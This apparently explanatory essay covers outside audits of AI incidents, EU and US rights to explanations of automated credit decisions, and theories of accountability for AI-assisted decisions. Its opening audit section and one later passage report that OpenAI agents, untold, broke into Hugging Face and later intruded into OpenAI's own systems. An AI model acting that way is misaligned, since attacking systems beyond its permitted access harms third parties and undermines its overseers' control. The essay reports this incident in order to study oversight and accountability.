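The company that runs an agent usually holds all the records, so an outside auditor depends on what the company is willing to share. To reach her own conclusions, she needs the complete logs, or at least the right to choose which ones to sample. She also needs the agent's full reasoning and instructions, a working copy of the model, access to staff who may speak freely, and enough time and computing power to examine it all.

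METR had much of this at OpenAI. It received full transcripts and could question nine researchers. But OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not include whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope.

Anthropic later agreed to give METR broad access to investigate cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two can extend it. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

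Auditors also need to be able to publish what they find. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's August report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, but it admits that knowing a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting choices.

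A company can withhold important evidence from the published version of an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

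That is a serious reason, since a report meant to warn people about rapid progress could otherwise contribute to it. But only METR, Anthropic and anyone else Anthropic allows can see the evidence for METR's estimate, so readers can't check it the way anyone with a computer can recheck a proof in Lean. They have to judge the estimate by METR's competence and independence.

A second auditor with the same access could reduce that dependence, especially if the company did not choose that auditor and could not exclude it from future work. A government regulator could do this if it had the power to demand the records and had staff who could understand them. It could tell the public whether it had reached the same figure without revealing the sensitive details.

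## What the law requires to be explained

METR could examine the records of OpenAI's agents because OpenAI agreed. The freelance designer has no such agreement with her bank, so what she can find out about her refusal depends largely on the law. In the European Union, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the newer AI Act. Since the 1970s, the United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

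### Decisions that no person makes

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if three conditions are met:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.
3. It has legal effects for that person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

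The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least give her the right to have a human step in, to give her point of view and to contest the decision.

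Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, if a person asks, an organisation must tell them that it made an automated decision about them and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decision's significance and likely consequences for them.

All of this applies if the bank's AI refuses the designer's loan by itself. But if a loan officer reads the file and decides for herself, Article 22 does not apply, and the designer has no clear right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The difficult cases are those where a machine produces a score or recommendation and a person acts on it.

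### When a credit score is itself the decision

Many lenders buy credit scores from another company, which can leave an applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

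If that argument had succeeded, the lender might have owed OQ an explanation that it could not give, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA, which did know, would have owed her nothing. The Court avoided this result by treating the score itself as the decision. It reasoned that "decision" is a broad term, that SCHUFA's scoring is automated profiling, and that the score affected OQ significantly because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

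SCHUFA's scoring is therefore forbidden in such cases unless an exception applies, even if the person scored never objects. The German court that asked for the ruling doubted that German law provided an exception, because the law regulated how companies use scores but not how they produce them.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how closely banks follow the score. The Court set no threshold. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score very probably counts as the decision. If it refuses 60, because its officers often find good reasons to lend anyway, the score probably doesn't. The designer can't tell which kind of bank she is dealing with, because only the bank has the figures.

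The ruling is harder still to apply to the arrangement HIIG's researchers describe, in which a bank feeds an outside score into its own traffic-light model and an analyst reviews the unclear cases. The outside score may be only one of several influences on the outcome. But when the bank's own model gives a red light and staff almost always follow it, the Court's reasoning suggests treating the red light as the decision.

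### What counts as an explanation

The word "explanation" appears in the GDPR's preamble but not in Article 15 or Article 22, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether people had a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had classed her as too great a risk for the contract.

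An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough. The agency gave her nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done its duty. CK went back to court, where an appointed expert thought she should receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

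The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand, and let her see which of her personal data the agency used. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it must also let her understand how the agency used them. The right exists because people can't give their side or contest a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

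The Court found it insufficient to hand over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, without further explanation. A detailed description of every step is also insufficient, because almost nobody could follow it. Complexity doesn't excuse an organisation from explaining its system, which is an argument for Rudin's readable models. A short points score would probably be enough, since the designer could see where she lost points.

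The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. But a sentence such as "With 4,000 euros more income last year, you would have been approved" does not tell the applicant which other data the bank used, so a cautious bank would probably list those as well.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A bank can't meet that requirement with a plausible story an officer puts together after the refusal. The reasons a language model gives for its own recommendation are also risky, because models often omit what influenced them. SHAP values are harder to judge, because they change with the baseline and the Court has not ruled on which baseline a bank should use.

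CK could not have detected an unfaithful explanation by herself. She learned that something was wrong only because the agency told her that her score was good, which contradicted the refusal. The Court held that the agency would have to explain that discrepancy, but it did not adopt the expert's suggestion to give her other people's scores for comparison. More than five years after she won in 2019, the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her.

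### Who sees the trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy protected it from telling CK more. Austrian law supported this argument, since it generally gave people no right to see their data if access would endanger a business secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another customer's data, must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see.

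This arrangement separates explaining a decision from checking it. The designer might receive one paragraph, while the authority examines the model, reruns her application and checks whether the paragraph is true. That would address much of the worry that a model's owner can make an explanation look innocent. But it works only if the authority has staff who can test a model and the time to do it. Most refused applicants will also never take a dispute that far.

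The rules may also change. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its position in February, after which it will negotiate with the member states. Until they agree on a new law, the present Article 22 and both rulings stand.

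### The AI Act's duties to record, inform and oversee

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, unless the purpose is to detect fraud. Most of the duties concern what a system's developers and users must be able to find out, rather than what a credit applicant is told.

- **Logs (Article 12).** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. For credit, the article does not list what each record must contain. A log could therefore show that the bank's model scored the designer 540 at 10:14 without showing why.
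- **Information for deployers (Article 13).** A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as the bank. The developer must make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output, and must supply instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well it performs for particular groups.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias in themselves, override its output and stop it.

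An auditor would find all of this useful, but none of it explains why the bank refused the designer. If an auditor reads in the instructions that the developer never tested the model on people with interrupted incomes, for example, she knows where to start.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from almost any high-risk system listed in Annex III. The person affected can ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

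Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. An officer may have made it herself, as long as she based it on the system's output. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so its main use will be in cases the GDPR doesn't cover.

There may be few such cases among consumer loans. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for an explanation whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. If the designer wants the 15,000 euros for private purposes, the directive may be her simplest route to an explanation, depending on how her country has put it into national law.

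### Whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes this to late technical standards and to member states' delays in setting up the bodies that assess AI systems. The duties on logs, information and oversight now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

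Going by the dates alone, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the default date for provisions without a special one. The amended Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. The law firm Steptoe also notes that the amendments don't change the dates of duties they don't specifically address.

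If the designer relied on Article 86 today, a bank could reasonably reply that the article covers only high-risk systems, and that the rule making Annex III systems high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, doesn't apply to them until December 2027. The designer could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. She could also point out that the legislators chose precisely what to delay, even exempting one paragraph of Article 6 from the delay, and did not delay Article 86.

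The bank's stronger reply rests on the amended Article 111, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 and never changes its design might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. But systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

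On the most defensible reading, Article 86 is formally in force but probably does little for a refused borrower before December 2027. After that, much will depend on whether retraining a model on newer loans counts as a significant change in its design. A court will have to settle both points.

### Specific reasons for a refusal in the United States

In American law, refusing credit triggers the duty to explain, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A notice of refusal, called an adverse action notice, must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

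The lender must give its principal reasons. It can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the required score, so "you scored 540 and needed 600" would break the rule. But the notice can be very short. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

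When a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors that the system scored. Under the commentary, a lender can choose these reasons in several ways, such as by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed or among all applicants.

In an invented example, the designer gets 60 points for income stability and 80 for her debts. Applicants who just passed scored 95 and 105 on average, so she falls short of them by 35 points on income and 25 on debts, and income ranks first. Compared with the averages for all applicants, 110 and 140, she falls short by 50 and 60, so debts rank first. Both rankings are acceptable, and the order depends on the comparison group, which is the same baseline problem that arises in feature attribution.

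In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator for consumer lending, took the position that these duties apply in full to lenders that use AI models. A lender could not excuse vague reasons by saying that its model was too complex to understand. If it relied on post hoc explanations, it had to be able to confirm that they were accurate, and the Bureau warned that this might be impossible for some models.

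The Bureau can easily withdraw guidance of this kind, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would still apply without the circulars. But without such guidance, lenders have less warning of how a regulator or court will judge a doubtful explanation from a complex model.

Two states have written requirements that go further. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, would require an organisation to state the main reasons for an adverse decision, how the AI contributed, and what kinds of data it used and from where. People could also correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. But legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 to reconsider it, so the 2024 wording may no longer describe a lender's duties.

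California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. People will be able to ask how the system's logic worked and how it affected the decision about them. The rules cover lending, but California's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes most of the data in a loan application. So the federal notice would probably remain the designer's main source of reasons in California.

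### What the designer would be told

Suppose the drop in income was the main reason for the refusal and each law applies to her case. The bank might write to her as follows.

| Law | What the letter could say | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the decision was solely automated | "Our system used your income over three years, your debts and your repayment record. It scored you 540, and we lend from 600. The fall in your income lowered your score most. With 4,000 euros more last year, we would have approved you. You can ask an employee to review this, give your side and contest the decision." | Whether people returning from parental leave really repay less often |
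| AI Act, Article 86 | "A scoring system rated your application, and our officer relied on its rating when she refused it. The main elements of the decision were the fall in your income and the size of the loan." | How much more income she would have needed |
| US Regulation B | "Principal reasons: irregular income; income insufficient for the amount requested." | That an AI was involved, and how much each reason counted |

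Any of the three letters would let her reply that she had been on parental leave. The European letter gives her much more to argue with, but she may have to ask for it, and the bank may first dispute that the law applies. The American letter gives little detail, but she can get the reasons whether a person or a model made the decision. Neither letter would reveal a mistake she can't recognise, such as a model treating all self-employed people as worse risks than they are.

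### Adding a person to avoid the rules

A bank could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an officer approve every automated refusal. If the officer's signature counted as a human decision, the bank would no longer have to justify automating the decision or explain its logic to the applicant. Banks would then have an incentive to pay staff to sign refusals unread, which is worse than automating them openly.

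European data protection authorities warn in their guidelines on automated decisions that organisations can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The Court of Justice relied on these guidelines in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the system's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated.

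Courts have also examined whether the people who sign off on decisions really review them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the human involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU expressly worried that the rules on automated decisions could be circumvented. It refused to treat a score as mere preparation for somebody else's decision when that person almost always follows it, so an officer's routine signature doesn't exempt the agency that produced the score.

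These responses deal fairly well with a reviewer who does nothing, but less well with one who does a little. Suppose an officer spends six minutes on each file and overturns two of every hundred refusals. She clearly changes some outcomes, but perhaps only in cases with an obvious typing error. However, her low rate of overturned refusals doesn't prove that she is careless, because the system may usually be right.

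To decide, a regulator would want to know how long she spends on each file, whether she opens the documents, and what happens to her if she disagrees with the system. The bank has this information and the designer doesn't, so the rule works only if somebody can compel the bank to produce it.

Lawmakers have tried to make the test more precise. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. California's rules require the human reviewer to know how to interpret the system's output, to review it along with other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. A business can document all three, which makes the test easier to enforce but also makes it easier to appear compliant without meaningful review.

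The alternative is to require an explanation whether or not a person was involved. Regulation B has always done so, the Consumer Credit Directive applies if automated processing played any part, and Article 86 applies if the decision was based on the system's output. Under such rules, a bank gains little by adding a nominal reviewer, because it still owes the designer an explanation. It could argue that its officer didn't base her decision on the output, but she would then need to give her own reasons. This seems the better design for explanations, but Article 22 also restricts which decisions an organisation may automate at all, and for that purpose the law still has to distinguish decisions a person really made from those a person merely signed.

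## Who answers for a decision an AI helped to make

The law can require a bank to tell the freelance designer why it refused her loan. But nobody has to answer for the refusal unless someone can question the bank, judge whether its reasons are good enough, and impose consequences if they aren't.

### What it takes to hold someone accountable

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or an organisation, such as a bank, and the forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. An ombudsman who can't punish anyone still counts as a forum, because others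 may act on her findings.

By this definition, transparency isn't enough for accountability. A bank that published its scoring formula would be transparent, but it wouldn't be accountable unless a particular forum examined what it had done.

If the designer complains to a financial ombudsman, some steps require an explanation of the AI and others only require the right person.

| Step | What the ombudsman needs to know about the AI | Who has to be available |
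|---|---|---|
| The bank reports what happened | Which system it used and what the system recommended | Someone with access to the records |
| The bank justifies using the system | How well the system did in tests | Whoever approved it |
| The bank justifies this refusal | Why the system scored her low, if the refusal rests on the score | Someone who can find out |
| The ombudsman questions the bank and judges | Nothing more if the bank broke a plain rule, but the reasons if the dispute is about how it weighed the facts | Someone who must reply |
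| The bank faces consequences | Nothing | Someone who can reverse the refusal, pay compensation or change the system |

The ombudsman can tell from the file whether the bank counted one of the designer's debts twice, without knowing anything about the model. But if the designer objects that her parental leave counted against her, the ombudsman needs an explanation of the recommendation, or at least a test of what the system would have recommended without the drop in income.

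The final step requires a person with power over the system. An officer who signed the refusal but can't adjust the model or stop using it is the wrong person to punish, because the bank would treat the next applicant the same way.

### When nobody could have foreseen the outcome

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that we cannot justly hold anyone responsible for what some machines do. We can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine provides instructions that describe how it will behave, and anyone who follows them when operating it takes over control and responsibility. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

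Machines that learn while in use don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better programming could not have prevented all such mistakes, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society has to find another way to deal with the gap.

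An obvious reply is that somebody chose to install a machine that was bound to make some errors. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate issue. He also dismisses statistics, because even if 97% of elevators run close to their best, a particular one might not. His view of statistics seems too strict. A bank can't foresee which applicants its model will misjudge, but it knows there will be some, so it can offer appeals and set money aside for compensation.

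Accountability also differs from blame. Blaming someone for an outcome may require that she controlled it, but she can be made to explain herself and pay for the damage even if she didn't. Employers, for example, often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. A forum can likewise ask a bank why it used a system and order it to compensate a customer, even if nobody deserves blame for the error. Matthias himself notes that when a Mars rover is lost through no one's fault, society blames nobody and shares the cost.

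Babushkina, a philosopher at the University of Twente, looks instead at what a person owes others before acting. In her example, someone has to decide whether to adopt an animal they can't see, and knows only that an AI has rated it very likely to be a dog. The AI has learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background of photographs, so it may classify a wolf on grass as a dog. Babushkina argues that responsible people have to evaluate their reasons for believing the output, and that using AI doesn't excuse them from this. Those who buy or test the system can reasonably be expected to make that evaluation, because they can ask which photographs it learned from, but someone who sees only a percentage can do little except refuse to rely on it.

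The gap is also narrower for systems that stop learning before anyone uses them. A bank's scoring model usually stays the same until the bank retrains it, so the bank can test it before using it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are closer to what Matthias had in mind, since nobody had told them to attack it. But people at OpenAI had decided how to isolate the agents and how closely to watch them, and a forum could ask those people to justify their decisions.

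### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes the opposite problem, in which people blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but designers had left out the gauge, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident.

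In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. The crew raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. At one point the angle was so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and Elish observes that this rule stayed the same while computers took over more of the flying.

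The article also covers a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had misclassified her, and the car's own automatic braking was switched off. After the article appeared, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

A difficulty for Elish's account is that the operators did contribute to these accidents. The safety driver was looking down shortly before the crash and could have braked if she had been watching the road. Elish doesn't deny this, but argues that operators take more than their share of the blame. There is no agreed way to measure those shares, so people can reasonably disagree about any particular case.

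The operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation. If so, bodies that assign blame could sometimes avoid blaming the wrong party by waiting until they know more.

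Full responsibility can make operators careful only if they have the time, information and authority to act on their doubts. A bank officer who signs her fortieth recommendation of the afternoon has little of any of these. If the bank names her to an ombudsman as the responsible employee, it has met the demand that someone answer for the decision, but the manager who set her workload never has to appear before the ombudsman. The ombudsman should therefore ask what she could have changed, and then question the people who could have changed the rest.

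### Whether people are owed reasons

A forum can complete several steps without understanding the AI, but *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that accountability often requires explanation. The argument starts from people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around them and challenge mistakes. This interest matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare agencies and, in many societies, lenders. In Washington, D.C., schools fired teachers partly on the basis of a secret and complex model. Sarah Bax, a teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

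Vredenburgh argues that people need reasons for decisions even if audits can uncover unfairness without them. She cites Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them after taking personality tests. He had bipolar disorder, and a friend told him that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they are unlikely to see what is wrong with using a test unless the employer says why it considers the test relevant to the job.

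Vredenburgh argues that people are owed the general rules behind a decision, the reasons for those rules, and free expert help, but usually not a full account of how a system processed their case. The designer's bank would have to tell her that it treats a fall in income as a warning sign, and why. An adviser could then help her argue that parental leave should be an exception. Providing the rules and advisers would cost much less than writing an individual explanation for everyone.

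The proposal becomes less convincing when the rules come from a simple model that only approximates a complicated one. Rudin objects that the approximation may be wrong about the case in dispute. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems allow only rough explanations. She would forbid such systems where they impose serious harms or withhold entitlements and the people affected have no chance to understand how to comply. She also accepts that an explanation can't help someone overturn a decision if there is no way to appeal.

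*No right to an explanation*, by contrast, distinguishes several things people might mean by a right to an explanation and argues that in most cases they have no such right.

### Whether a good record can replace reasons

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that tested reliability can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and careful trials have often proved more trustworthy than theories about why a treatment works. London would allow opaque systems only for the specific tasks on which they have done well in tests. He thinks this also supports accountability, presumably because reviewers can check whether an organisation kept to those tasks.

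Maya Krishnan, also a philosopher, argued in 2020 that people want to understand a model mainly to reach another goal, such as detecting discrimination. She argued that they can often reach that goal directly, for example by examining the data the model learned from and comparing its decisions about men and women.

These arguments are strong when a forum asks why an organisation used a system. A lender that can show good test results has a better answer than one that can only describe how its model works. The arguments do less for the designer, whose application the lender may have refused in error without ever finding out.

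### Whether people explain themselves any better

Another objection is that we ask more of machines than of people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard. Hill rejects their argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, and sets it out in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, demanding more transparency from them is a mistake.

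A well-known experiment supports the first premise. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more explanation from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (described by Emma Young for the British Psychological Society, 2022).

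Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that people who give a reason often commit themselves to it. If an officer says she refused the designer because of her unstable income, she puts herself under pressure to treat the next such applicant the same way, and a colleague can object if she doesn't. Her stated reason can therefore become a good guide to her future decisions, even if it was a poor account of the original one. A LIME or SHAP explanation has no such effect on the model it describes. Peters claims only that this sometimes makes human decisions more transparent, not that people are always more transparent or more accurate.

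This is a good reason to value an officer's explanation, but it depends on someone comparing that explanation with what she does next. It also does little for the designer if the officer's real reason was different. A bank could make a similar commitment on behalf of its model by adopting the stated reasons as policy and testing whether later recommendations follow them. The commitment would then belong to the bank, which can face consequences for breaking it.

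The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. A flaw in a scoring model can affect every customer of the bank, while a biased officer affects only the applicants she sees, so asking more of the model is justified. And if human decisions are as opaque as Zerilli and colleagues suggest, one could equally conclude that people should explain themselves better. Vredenburgh's right to explanation applies to opaque bureaucracies as well as to algorithms.

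### What compulsory human review achieves

Lawmakers often require a person to review what an algorithm recommends, which means there is somebody to question about the decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require.

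His evidence came from experiments on overreliance and research on courts and public agencies. People struggled to tell good predictions from bad ones, and when they overruled an algorithm, they often made the outcome worse or less fair. In Kentucky, for example, judges were more likely to override a recommendation against cash bail when a moderate-risk defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white.

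Green argues that the requirement does harm as well as failing to help. It reassures the public, so agencies can adopt flawed systems that they might otherwise have had to defend. It also shifts responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose and built a system to the employees who use it, creating a moral crumple zone. Green would instead require agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can really oversee it, and then to obtain democratic approval.

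More recent work partly supports him. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research in which tools that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When the tools later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola warns that human review can become "procedural theater" as American states write it into their rules, and recommends testing whether reviewers still catch failures after long use of a system.

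But removing the reviewer isn't always an improvement. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave a judge risk scores in some bail cases and not in others. The scores didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions, but the judge, with or without the scores, generally did better than the scores would have done alone. Green's proposal also has a drawback, because an agency would have to prove the new system's worth when the human process it replaces never had to pass such a test. Neither objection changes his central point that an agency has to find out whether its reviewers correct mistakes, because requiring them to review decisions doesn't show that they do.

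### Robodebt: a simple sum that ran for years

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated method, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. People's benefits depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The system divided these totals evenly across the fortnights.

A student might earn 26,000 dollars in thirteen fortnights of full-time work, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other thirteen. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her income would be 1,000 dollars a fortnight, even when she earned nothing. The system would therefore calculate that she had been overpaid, and she would have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

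Staff used to investigate whether a mismatch in the records meant that someone owed money, but the government had delegated that judgement to an automated system. The system used no machine learning, and an official could have explained its whole method in two sentences. Vredenburgh uses the example to show that a general explanation can be enough, because once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

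That helped individuals but did not stop the scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would be unlawful. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. An appeal might have produced a binding judgment, but the government did not appeal and kept sending out debt notices. In Bovens's terms, a forum had heard the explanation and condemned the conduct, but the government faced no consequences beyond the individual cases.

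This changed in November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court brought by Deanna Amato, one of the recipients. By then the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people. It later refunded what it had collected and settled a class action. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and severely criticised ministers and senior officials. The following year, an official inquiry found that twelve current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further 475 million dollars.

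Matthias's theory doesn't fit Robodebt, because the calculation did what people had designed it to do and lawyers had foreseen the problem. Elish's fits only loosely, because the people harmed by the error for years were the recipients, who had to disprove their debts and had even less control than an operator. There was no forum that could stop the whole scheme early, and reading the formula could not have created one.

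### State v. Loomis: a secret weighting and a judge who signs

In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the proprietary tool that Rudin criticises, which rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned this rating when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

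The court had delegated the estimate of risk to COMPAS, while the judge still chose the sentence. Loomis could see his scores and check the answers and criminal record they were based on. But the company that made COMPAS treated the weighting of these facts as a trade secret, so neither he nor the judge could find out why they led to a high risk score. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process.

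In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, which the trial judge said he would have imposed even without the COMPAS risk score. The court ruled that judges may consider the score if it doesn't decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that they must give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the score. Reports containing a score must warn judges that the weighting is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority defendants.

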